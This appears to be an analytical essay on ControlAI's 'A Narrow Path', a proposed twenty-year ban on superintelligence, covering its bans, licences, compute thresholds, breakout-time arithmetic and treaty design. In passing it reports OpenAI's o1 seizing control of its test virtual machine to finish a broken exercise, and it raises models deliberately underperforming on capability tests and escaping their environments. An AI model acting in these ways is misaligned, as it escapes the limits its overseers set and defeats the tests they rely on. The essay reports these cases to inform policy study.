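# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan for a twenty-year ban on superintelligence

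## What the plan proposes and why it asks for twenty years

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence for at least twenty years. ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns on the security risks of advanced AI, published it in October 2024. The plan is based on the belief that superintelligence built with today's knowledge would probably end in human extinction. It proposes national laws, international institutions and scientific research to prevent this, and then a way to develop powerful AI that people can control.

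Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. In 2023, a year before the plan appeared, Miotti argued in *Time* that preventing extinction from AI would take strong international coordination. Some of the group's other work was narrower. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, mentions recommendations for the Bletchley Park summit on AI, lobbying over the European Union's AI Act and a campaign against deepfakes.

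In *A Narrow Path*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 7 October, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) presented the plan as their "best attempt" at a comprehensive answer to extinction risk. The user davekasten is David Kasten, who worked on policy and operations at ControlAI. Tolga seems to be Tolga Bilge, whom the Longterm Wiki lists with Miotti as an author of the group's newsletter. James Newport, a former head of policy at ControlAI, also claims co-authorship. On the blog dw2, David Wood, who chaired a webinar about the plan that November, called Miotti the lead author.

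In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, from the same October, Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases possibly smarter than all humans combined. An AI that outdoes a skilled person at most intellectual work would meet the first description but might fall well short of the second. In its 2025 submission, ControlAI objected even to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. It argued that companies intend to hand much of their AI research to such systems, after which no company or country would control what came next.

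Much of the plan also depends on counting computation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, so the total is a rough measure of the computing used. ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a data centre's computing power.

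### Why ControlAI thinks building it now would be fatal

The argument begins with a handful of companies. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that they have made superintelligence their explicit goal and are spending tens of billions of dollars on it, with hundreds of billions to follow.

Those companies cannot tell beforehand what a new model will be able to do. Gus Docker, the interviewer, objected by pointing to scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data. Miotti answered that these are observed patterns with no underlying theory. Developers can use them to predict that ten times the computing power will give a more capable system, but not at what point the system will write code as well as a professional or start to persuade people. They may still be finding new abilities a year after testing a model. Miotti thinks the field lacks any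 way of measuring intelligence, much as people once had no measure of temperature. Nobody can work out how much intelligence is too much and stop safely short of it, the way an engineer can work out how many cars a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. The argument holds even if some prediction is possible, as long as there is a real chance that a developer crosses a dangerous line without knowing, and abilities that turn up late make that plausible.

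Another problem is control. ChatGPT seemed helpful and well behaved to Docker, and he asked why that wouldn't continue. Developers get much of that behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Miotti compared this to using sweets and a stick to raise an animal you don't understand. The method shapes what the system does in training but reveals little about what is going on inside it or how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Miotti also doubts that the companies expect this method to work on superintelligence. They are building agents that act on their own, and they already use AI to help develop the next AI. Even if one company solved the problem, it couldn't make its competitors or another country use the solution.

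Miotti concludes from this that extinction is the default outcome. This is the weakest step in the argument, because not knowing how to control a system doesn't show that it will kill people. The system would also have to act against human interests and win. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti supports the conclusion mostly by comparing an AI agent to a hostile foreign force, since it takes actions and can anticipate what its opponents will do, while a nuclear weapon stays where its owners put it. Miotti acknowledges that some people remain sceptical. But someone who thinks the danger is far lower could still accept much of the policy, because even a modest chance of extinction is a strong reason to wait.

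Docker also objected that, historically, inventors have usually got a product working before anyone had the theory. People built steam engines, watched some fail and improved the design. Miotti replied that a factory explosion or a plane crash leaves survivors who can learn from it, whereas a technology whose accidents could reach all of humanity allows very few second attempts, if any. The makers of the first atomic bomb could at least use nuclear physics to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Much depends on how AI would fail. People might learn from accidents in the ordinary way if serious but survivable ones came first, but they would not if the first uncontrolled system were already too capable to stop.

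### A reader checks the footnotes

Soon after publication, a reader on LessWrong, a forum with many members who work on AI safety, checked four factual claims in the plan's introduction against the sources in its footnotes and found that they supported only two of the claims.

The worst sourcing failure was in the claim that people can create AI that rivals humanity. Its footnote cited a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. An IQ test is a strange way to measure an AI system, and a high score on a test designed for people would not show that the system rivals humanity. The reader still thought the claim was probably true. The other failure was an unsourced sentence about "reasonable" estimates, apparently of what superintelligence would cost.

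One of the two claims that passed was that companies treat superintelligence as a matter of when, not if. The footnotes cited an essay by the chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO and an announcement of research grants from OpenAI. A second commenter objected that the essay gave only its author's personal views and that both texts used hedged wording such as "could arrive". The commenter seems to be right about the wording. The other claim, that scientists, industry leaders and politicians acknowledge the risk of extinction, mostly held up. Two open letters and a statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman support it well, but the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, also cited in the footnotes, had spoken of losing control of AI only in the "most unlikely but extreme cases".

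The case for a ban does not depend on either of the failed claims, which concern ChatGPT's IQ and the price of superintelligence. The successful claims give it only limited support. A list of eminent people who take extinction seriously is a reason to investigate the risk, but it does not establish that they are right. The reader also found many unsupported statements in the passages on the problem and its solution, but was willing to forgive them if later chapters supplied the evidence.

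### How soon superintelligence might arrive

ControlAI estimated in 2024 that superintelligence was 3 to 15 years away, which meant it would arrive between about 2027 and 2039. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the range came from views in the field. Altman had recently suggested about three years or a little more. The fifteen-year end allows for the possibility that adding computing power brings smaller gains and progress has to come from better algorithms and other advances.

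Later estimates are mostly towards the early end. In March 2025 ControlAI told the White House that AGI might be only two to four years away, citing technical progress, public statements by the heads of AI companies and private conversations with their staff. According to Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence itself in about two or three years. AGI need not be superintelligent, but ControlAI expects companies to use it in building superintelligence.

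Miotti thinks the exact date matters little, because even fifteen years would go badly if governments had no plan. That is a fair argument for planning, but the date matters a great deal to the plan's chances of success. Miotti called even five to ten years a challenging deadline for governments, and if Irving is right, they have less time than that to get the first laws in place.

### Why twenty years

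Docker asked why A Narrow Path proposes twenty years rather than five or fifty. Miotti called the number a "forcing function". Policy proposals tend to be vague, and it is easy to defend each measure by saying it helps a little. A fixed period makes the authors ask whether they would expect all the measures together, if in force, to hold off superintelligence for that long. If they wouldn't, the plan has a gap. Miotti compared this to working through a mathematical proof.

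A Narrow Path asks for twenty years because governments and sciences move slowly. Countries would have to pass safety laws, reach a global agreement, set up new international institutions and lay the foundations of a science of intelligence that does not yet exist. Miotti believes they could finish sooner if everything went quickly, but allows for the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long a project will take, because missing this deadline would be too dangerous. Some of Miotti's acquaintances consider twenty years too short, and Miotti thinks that people who know how long it takes to build institutions and sciences generally lean that way. The figure is not an estimate of how long the control problem will take to solve, which would be hard to make given how little anyone understands these systems.

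Others would accept a shorter delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed an essay by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had both worked on *AI 2027*, an earlier essay that was much discussed by AI researchers and the press. Larsen wants development to stretch over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Kokotajlo wants a delay for much the same reason as Miotti, to give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. One argument for keeping any delay short is the objection, which Wood records on dw2, that restrictions would hold back tools that might deal with climate change, cancer and ageing.

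The ban could also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, together with strong public support. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, reports that some 68,000 people had signed the statement by late 2025. Docker similarly suggested to Miotti that in principle the ban should last for as long as the problems take to solve, and that twenty years is something for people to coalesce around. Miotti agreed. A condition fits the argument better, because the danger would end when people learned to control superintelligence, whatever the year, but a date is more useful for testing whether a set of laws is strong enough. Miotti's phrase, "at least 20 years", leaves room for a longer ban if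 the science takes longer.

Another concern is whether any ban could last that long. On dw2, Wood describes the argument that it couldn't: few countries can train the most powerful models now, but better hardware and software will spread that ability, and some rogue group will eventually use it. Wood replies that narrow AI could improve monitoring as fast as other advances make evasion easier, that fewer people will want to build superintelligence once they understand the risk, and that the visible benefits of safer AI will further reduce the temptation. The last two points are guesses about how people will feel. The first is a technical prediction that would have to hold for the full twenty years for the ban to last.

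### Three phases, and what stays legal

Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries would put in place immediately. The laws would prohibit certain dangerous kinds of AI, including systems that improve other AI systems, and require licences for the most powerful models and the largest data centres. This phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

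Phase 1, Stability, aims to keep those laws in force. A government that holds back while its rivals press on will soon doubt that its restraint is worthwhile. ControlAI therefore proposes an international monitoring body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a joint laboratory whose proven benefits member countries would share.

In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and predict what a system can do before they build it. They would use that knowledge to develop transformative AI, which could automate much human work but would remain a tool. The plan does not aim for superintelligence even in this phase.

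The numbering suggests a strict order, but Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, a panellist at Wood's webinar, said on dw2 that work on Phase 1 can start before Phase 0 is complete, though stopping the advance towards AGI comes first. He was replying to an audience member who worried that power over AI would become concentrated while the world was still working on Phase 0.

Other AI development would continue during the ban. Miotti expects it to transform work and education within five to ten years even if nobody builds superintelligence. The favourite example of AI that could continue is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is far better than people at that task, and its developer can be fairly confident that it will produce only protein structures. Similarly, a neural network used to look for cancer in medical images cannot run code or break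 into other computers. ControlAI told the White House that narrow systems like these could serve cancer research, economic growth and national security.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a developer could in principle demonstrate limits on what a general system can do, for example by showing that it had learned no chemistry, but that nobody had done so yet. Even a narrow system, such as a stronger AlphaFold covering most of chemistry and biology, might help someone design a new pathogen. Miotti accepts that such misuse would remain a problem even after people had learned to keep AI under control.

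## Stopping superintelligence within a country: prohibitions, licences and computing limits

In Phase 0, each government would ban superintelligence, AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can leave the environment their developers put them in, and AIs whose developers can't show what those AIs are unable to do. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 policy brief with separate British and American versions, briefly defines each ban. The bans would apply to models of any size, including those too small to need a licence.

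### Superintelligence itself

ControlAI would forbid any AI that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks. An agent that outdid people at research, programming and persuasion would be illegal, but AlphaFold would stay legal because it does only one thing. Without this ban, a company could in principle build superintelligence while obeying the other three rules, by using human researchers, confining the system well and writing a safety case that covered only the dangers on the regulator's list.

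It is hard to tell when a system has become superintelligent because there is no good measure of intelligence. A government that banned only superintelligence itself would probably act too late, so the plan also bans things that inspectors could look for earlier.

ControlAI's later *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 2026 draft law for Britain, uses a different definition of superintelligence: AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Lawmakers may find this easier to picture than general intelligence, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets the definition. The draft therefore makes it a crime to recklessly risk developing such a system. A court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved an AI's ability to hack, manipulate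 people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own.

### AIs that improve other AIs

Miotti thinks all the rest depends on this ban. Suppose a government limits how large a model can be. An AI that discovers better training methods could make a model of the permitted size more capable, and the improved model could then do the same again, faster than people could follow. The size limit would still be in force, but it would no longer restrict capability very much.

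ControlAI would ban "found systems" from improving other found systems. It coined the term for software that developers create through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it line by line. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody designs the result or fully understands it. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that GPT-4 should not considerably help to develop GPT-5. ControlAI limited the ban to found systems because a ban on all software that improves software would outlaw a lot of harmless work. Handwritten code that optimises other handwritten code would remain legal, and an AI company could still use AI to transcribe its meetings.

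On LessWrong, a reader argued that the ban wasn't worth having because it would deal with few dangers that the other bans missed, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. A co-author of the plan replied that the definition of found systems made the policy much less burdensome, because it now applied to "a very small subset of all AI activities". The reader then asked whether nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, was a found system, which would still make the policy fairly onerous.

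The reader was right about the term. Miotti gives ChatGPT as an example of a found system. But found systems are not themselves banned, and a company could keep selling a chatbot as long as nobody used it to build better AI. The rule mainly burdens AI developers, especially those that rely heavily on their own models. ControlAI's 2025 brief also blurs the distinction between found systems and handwritten software. It forbids AI systems to improve other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" means the ban also covers the handwritten software that the definition was meant to spare.

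Docker raised a harder case, in which an OpenAI researcher asks a language model for some code and uses it to improve the company's systems. Miotti called this a matter of degree. He said that the danger grows as people delegate more of the work, that companies should train their staff not to do it, and that courts would settle borderline cases. In the same interview he exempted Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. ControlAI has since gone further. The 2026 bill would criminalise AI-run hardware design, along with other automated AI research, if the AI materially influences the methods and no person has approved them before each important stage.

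In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) doubts that self-improvement is as likely as most people assume, because an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, for much the same reasons humans do. If Salib is right, an AI acting on its own might choose not to improve itself. But this does little to weaken the case for the ban, because companies are already directing their models to do this work.

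### AIs that can leave their environment

A developer usually runs a model inside a restricted environment, such as a virtual machine with no access to the rest of the network. Any other rule about a model depends on the model staying where its owner and the regulator can find it. Miotti says a system that can get out is like a prisoner who can open the cell.

Miotti's example of a breach comes from OpenAI's September 2024 report on tests of its o1 model. The testers gave o1 a hacking exercise that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of the virtual machine, started a new environment and solved the exercise there. It did not leave the server, and people disagreed about whether this counted as breaking out. Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases, since a company would otherwise be judging itself.

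The ban also covers access that a user has authorised, if the regulator considers it too broad. An assistant that can read one person's calendar would presumably be legal, but a trading agent with unrestricted access to a hedge fund's systems might not be.

The general version of ControlAI's brief would ban systems that are able to escape, while the British version would ban only the escape itself. Miotti's position in 2024 was close to the stricter, general version. He held that a developer that finds this ability must remove or constrain it, and that if it can't, the system should not exist. A ban on the act alone would be much easier to enforce in court, but it would apply only after a system had escaped.

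### Unbounded AI

Bounded AI is AI whose developer can show in advance which dangerous things it will be unable to do. Under the British wording, nobody could develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case covering its "capabilities of concern". The regulator would choose those capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and leave the method of proof to the developer. A network that only reads cancer scans would pass easily, but a general chatbot would fail if its developer's only evidence was that it had given harmless answers to some questions about pathogens.

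The other bans depend on this one because a regulator can't rule out escape or self-improvement in a system whose abilities nobody knows.

How hard it would be to comply depends on what counts as a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI, sorts the arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, which is closest to what Miotti means by a bounded system. But the general version of ControlAI's brief describes a safety case as an argument for why the AI "won't use" the capabilities of concern. A developer could try to meet that standard by arguing that its model is able to help someone make a pathogen but can be trusted not to. ControlAI needs the stricter standard of inability, given its view that nobody understands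 these systems well enough to predict how they will behave.

Even an argument that a model is incapable of something can be shaky. To show that a general model has no knowledge of chemistry, as Miotti suggests, a developer would have to check that the training data contained none and that the model had not inferred any from other text, which is much harder to check. A model with a web browser could also look chemistry up.

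### Three licences and a regulator

Above certain sizes, a developer would also need permission in advance. ControlAI's brief has a separate licence for training, for computing and for applications.

Applicants for the training licence, which is required above 10^25 FLOP, must present a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how they would shut down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.

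A Narrow Path would require data centres and cloud providers with more than 10^17 FLOP/s of computing capacity to hold a compute licence. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed, so almost any data centre built for serious AI work would need a licence. Licence holders would have to keep track of their hardware and check who their customers are, as banks do.

The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. Giving the model new tools or training it further could make it more dangerous than the version the regulator approved. Approval is automatic if the changes bring no significant new capability. In the American version, ControlAI also asks developers to declare the purpose and economic sector of each application. Otherwise a company could get approval for one narrow use of a dangerous general-purpose model and then sell it for others.

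ControlAI would give these powers to the government AI institutes that already test models. The American institute would become an independent agency under commissioners from both parties, and fees from the companies could pay for it. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. For breaches of the four bans, the regulator could revoke licences, delete the systems and pursue criminal charges against the developers.

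A LessWrong reader worried that a company might hesitate to shut down a profitable model when speed matters most, because doing so is expensive. The reader suggested giving the regulator the power to shut systems down and letting companies sue if it acted needlessly. ControlAI and the MP Alex Sobel have since drafted a similar measure, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let a British minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. The decision would no longer depend on the company, but a minister might also hesitate if hospitals and banks were using the same data centre.

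### When a model is too capable for its size

Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it has become less reliable because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments were basing their AI laws on training scale just as companies were turning to this method. Anthony Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human*, would also count the computing done when a model is used.

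Docker raised the problem with Miotti, who accepted that it challenges computing limits but not that it invalidates them. The four bans apply however a model gets its abilities. The data-centre licence also helps, since it covers computing power whether the owner uses it to train a model or to run one.

As a back-up to the computing threshold, the plan would test AIs on the same tasks as remote workers. The regulator would treat any AI that outperformed the workers as over the threshold. Miotti prefers this to exam-style benchmarks, which developers can train their models to beat, and wants governments and economists to develop it properly. A model might still deliberately do badly on the test. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves a short critique from a 2025 hackathon whose reviewer singled out that problem.

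The test may also come too late. Miotti says that once AI is as generally capable as a human, "we are in the danger territory", because it could do AI research. A model that beats remote workers on all the tasks has reached that point. It may even be illegal under the ban on superintelligence, in which case the developer would be applying for a licence for something it could not lawfully build. A lower threshold, such as matching people on a quarter of the tasks, would give the regulator more warning.

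### How long a rule-breaker would need

Miotti also wants to cap the total computing power of each data centre, so that training a forbidden model would take years. Arms-control experts call this period the breakout time, and inspectors could use it to notice the violation and respond.

The brief's figures are licensing thresholds, not ceilings, but they can illustrate the calculation. A data centre just small enough to avoid the compute licence runs at 10^17 FLOP/s. Training a model there at the 10^25 FLOP threshold would take 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, at full use around the clock. At a more realistic 40 per cent, it would take about eight years.

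The rule-breaker could shorten training by linking several data centres. A hundred working together perfectly would finish in about twelve days, but Miotti argues that they would take longer in practice, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training and connections between distant sites are slow.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for computing limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, developers would need about 216 times less after three years.

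| Years of progress | Computing for the same ability | Breakout time at 10^17 FLOP/s | Data-centre limit that would keep it at 3.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 years | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100 chips) |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 193 days | 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s (about 17 chips) |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 days | 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s (about 3 chips) |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 days | 4.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s (less than half a chip) |

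A model at the licensing threshold is not superintelligence, which might need far more computing. If it needed a hundred times more, the breakout time would start at over 300 years, but if that time shrank by a factor of six each year, it would be about two weeks after five years. The hundredfold margin would delay the fall to any given breakout time by only about two and a half years.

Progress may be slower than this. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs about $73. This means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year over seven years, partly because chips became cheaper. At that rate, three years of progress would still cut the breakout time in the table from 3.2 years to about two and a half months.

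ControlAI can reply that the regulator could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but the last column of the table shows that it would soon have little room to lower them further. By the third year, the government would have to license single chips. Lowering the training threshold instead would make more models subject to a licence but would not increase the time a rule-breaker needs.

Better algorithms would not make the ability tests and the four bans obsolete in the same way, because they don't depend on counting computation. But they work only if someone knows that the model exists, so they would work well against a large company with a public product and badly against a secret project in a small data centre.

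The most promising reply is that the ban would slow research. Companies would lose AI assistance in designing new models, and the computing limits would leave them less capacity for experiments. Losing that capacity could matter a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the slowdown would have to be drastic. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the breakout time would shrink to about 27 hours after ten years, halfway through the ban. Superintelligence presumably requires some minimum amount of computing, whatever the method, but nobody knows what that minimum is.

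Miotti (2026) accepts much of this in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that governments should act soon because better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible "within a few years". Acting early helps only if the ban then slows that progress. The plan's domestic measures could plausibly delay superintelligence by several years, but to delay it for the full twenty, governments would probably have to restrict research on algorithms too, including research by humans. ControlAI's 2026 bill would partly do this, since it penalises improving dangerous AI skills by any method.

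### The measures against the AI of 2026

When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, Miotti said that AIs were improving AIs to "some amount". By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes companies whose systems increasingly automate parts of their own development. Willison (2026) posted a chart showing that spending on AI per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, rose about fourfold from July to late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

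This looks very much like GPT-4 helping to build GPT-5. The ban now targets a real and growing practice, which strengthens the argument for it, but it would also force the companies to reorganise most of their engineering. The 2026 bill may be less strict here than the original plan, because it exempts work whose methods a person has approved before each important stage. Engineers could perhaps keep using AI to write code if they signed off the designs, though a company could reduce that approval to a formality.

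The computing thresholds have become a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable models at the time. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^25 FLOP after about fifteen months, and would then need no training licence unless the regulator had lowered the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests applying the rules to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing. This would keep the big laboratories under regulation however efficient they became, but it would not cover a small secret project.

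The closest benchmark to the remote-worker test is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is still a minority of projects, so the model does not outperform remote workers overall, but a regulator would have to set the test's pass mark very soon.

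Taken literally, the 2025 brief would require companies to withdraw the systems they already sell. It prohibits deploying a system without a safety case, with no exception for existing models, and Miotti said in 2024 that nobody had yet bounded a general system. Some models might also break the stricter form of the rule on escape. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and it would be hard to show that such a model could not escape the computer system it runs on.

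ControlAI no longer seems to want countries to give up precursors to superintelligence, at least not on their own. Leahy and Alfour class today's AI systems as precursors, and argue that a country that gave them up alone would lose economic and military strength. They want governments to regulate and monitor precursors through international agreements. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is stricter. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems, which might let companies keep using the rest of the model.

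Leaving current models on the market would make the ban far easier to pass, but the laboratories would keep the systems that now write most of their code. Inspectors would therefore have to check how each company uses its own models from day to day, which is much harder to see from outside than a large data centre.

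## Making the ban hold between countries, and what comes after it

In Phase 1, countries would sign a treaty committing them to the rules of Phase 0. Miotti and colleagues want the response to be "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed". Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the alternative is war, because a country that wanted to stop superintelligence without an agreement would have to force the others to stop, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

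### The Commission and its board

The International AI Safety Commission would monitor compliance with the treaty. It is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The Commission would similarly track the amount of computing power in each member country and check that the government enforces the four bans and runs a licensing system. Members could also monitor one another. Miotti wants sanctions against countries that break the rules.

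Counting chips is easier than finding out what a model can do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that a country's AI institute may get deep access only to models developed at home, because the tests require security clearances. Countries would then have to accept each other's results. The American and Chinese governments seem very unlikely to take the word of each other's institutes that a model is harmless, so the Commission would probably need its own testers with access to both countries' most secret models.

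No international body has that kind of power over AI today. Euronews (2026) reported in February that the UN had picked 40 experts for a new AI panel, but the panel's job is to assess the science, not to inspect anyone. Even so, it drew a complaint of "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate".

An Executive Board similar to the UN Security Council would make decisions. Major countries and supranational organisations would be permanent members with vetoes, and a wider council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. Wood's *The Narrow Path* (2024), a write-up of questions from the webinar, includes an audience member's objection that vetoes would make it impossible to get enough countries to comply. The questioner recalled that the veto had sunk the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Whitfield replied that countries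 could agree much sooner on a treaty that keeps vetoes than on one that removes them. They could sign a simple treaty first, just strong enough for Phase 0, and a stricter one later.

Whitfield is probably right about speed, but the first treaty would have a major weakness. The United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, could each veto any action against themselves. They would also have little reason to give up their vetoes in a second treaty, just as the permanent members of the Security Council have kept theirs since 1945.

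### GUARD

ControlAI also wants to give countries a positive reason to join the treaty. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD, would be a joint laboratory that could do more advanced research than private companies, under the security that governments use for military secrets. Miotti compares it to CERN, the physics laboratory that many European countries share. Governments afraid of falling behind could put their effort into GUARD instead of a national race. Once GUARD had proved a system safe, it would share the benefits with the treaty's members.

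The idea of a joint international laboratory predates the plan. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would have developed models above 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge, whom Scholefield and colleagues list among the plan's four authors, had suggested a joint laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively argues for a similar project, but one that aims to build AGI, whereas ControlAI wants GUARD to build powerful tools that stop well short of superintelligence.

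Docker asked why a country like Nigeria should expect to benefit. Many useful discoveries are also dangerous, so GUARD might keep them to itself. Miotti replied that GUARD could give some results only to member governments. This deals with the safety problem, but Nigeria would benefit less, since GUARD would often have the most reason to hold back its most valuable results. Nigeria might prefer a definite promise, such as a fixed share of the income from GUARD's work.

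It will also be hard to prove that an AI system is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe, so GUARD might have little to share until the science of Phase 2 advances. A commenter on the plan's announcement suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. But shareholders would press GUARD to release its systems early, and ControlAI wants a joint laboratory partly to escape that kind of pressure.

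### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

The treaty would also limit who can get hold of a dangerous model. Miotti argues that every extra country or group with access adds to the chance of disaster and makes other governments less willing to hold back. The limit would cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run or alter the model. Miotti objects to this only when a model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because terrorists could download it.

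In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a model whose weights were private. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide until the department lifted the restriction at the end of the month. Nobody could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so a limit on open weights would have to apply before release. It would heavily affect Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have published the weights of leading models.

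### How inspectors would check

Miotti would start with methods that already exist. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and inspectors can visit them. Only a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could in principle trace chips from the factory. The cap on each data centre's computing power would give inspectors some time to catch a violation.

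Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre that serves chatbots to the public can look much like one that is training a forbidden model. Miotti proposes chips that report whether a training run is authorised, whether the developer's licence is still valid and how much computing the run has used. In October 2024 these were prototypes, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among those working on them. Miotti expects them to reveal far more than nuclear inspectors can see.

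That depends on who makes the chips. A country with its own chip industry could leave the mechanism out, and many of the chips already in data centres would never have had it. Governments may also refuse to let foreigners look so closely. *Treaty-Following AI* lists "potentially unpalatable compliance monitoring requirements" among the hurdles for AI agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that verification could leak secrets.

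Miotti thinks political agreement matters more than technology, and that inspectors could start with in-person visits while engineers improve the chips. This seems right for large data centres over the next few years. It is less convincing for the ban on AIs that improve other AIs, because a chip could show that a model was running but not whether it was helping to design its successor.

### Three precedents

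Miotti's main evidence that countries can do this is the control of nuclear weapons. Bombs need uranium or plutonium and AI needs chips, all of which are expensive and hard to make. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and only nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

The nuclear system works less well against countries determined to get round it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built bombs. North Korea joined, withdrew and built one too. A country can also come very close to having a bomb without breaking any rule. Carnegie Endowment (2011) explains that a member may produce even highly enriched uranium if it declares the material and puts it under IAEA safeguards. A country with large, fully declared data centres could be in the same position, breaking the AI treaty only when it started a forbidden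 training run.

Inspectors also have much less access to people, places and documents than the IAEA's original mandate suggests, according to Carnegie Endowment (2018). Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. It agreed in September to resume, but it has also threatened to leave the treaty, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) reports. The world has survived these failures because one more nuclear power does not mean extinction, but a single superintelligence could cause it if ControlAI is right. The nuclear treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals, whereas ControlAI would ask the leading AI powers to stop pursuing superintelligence while they are ahead.

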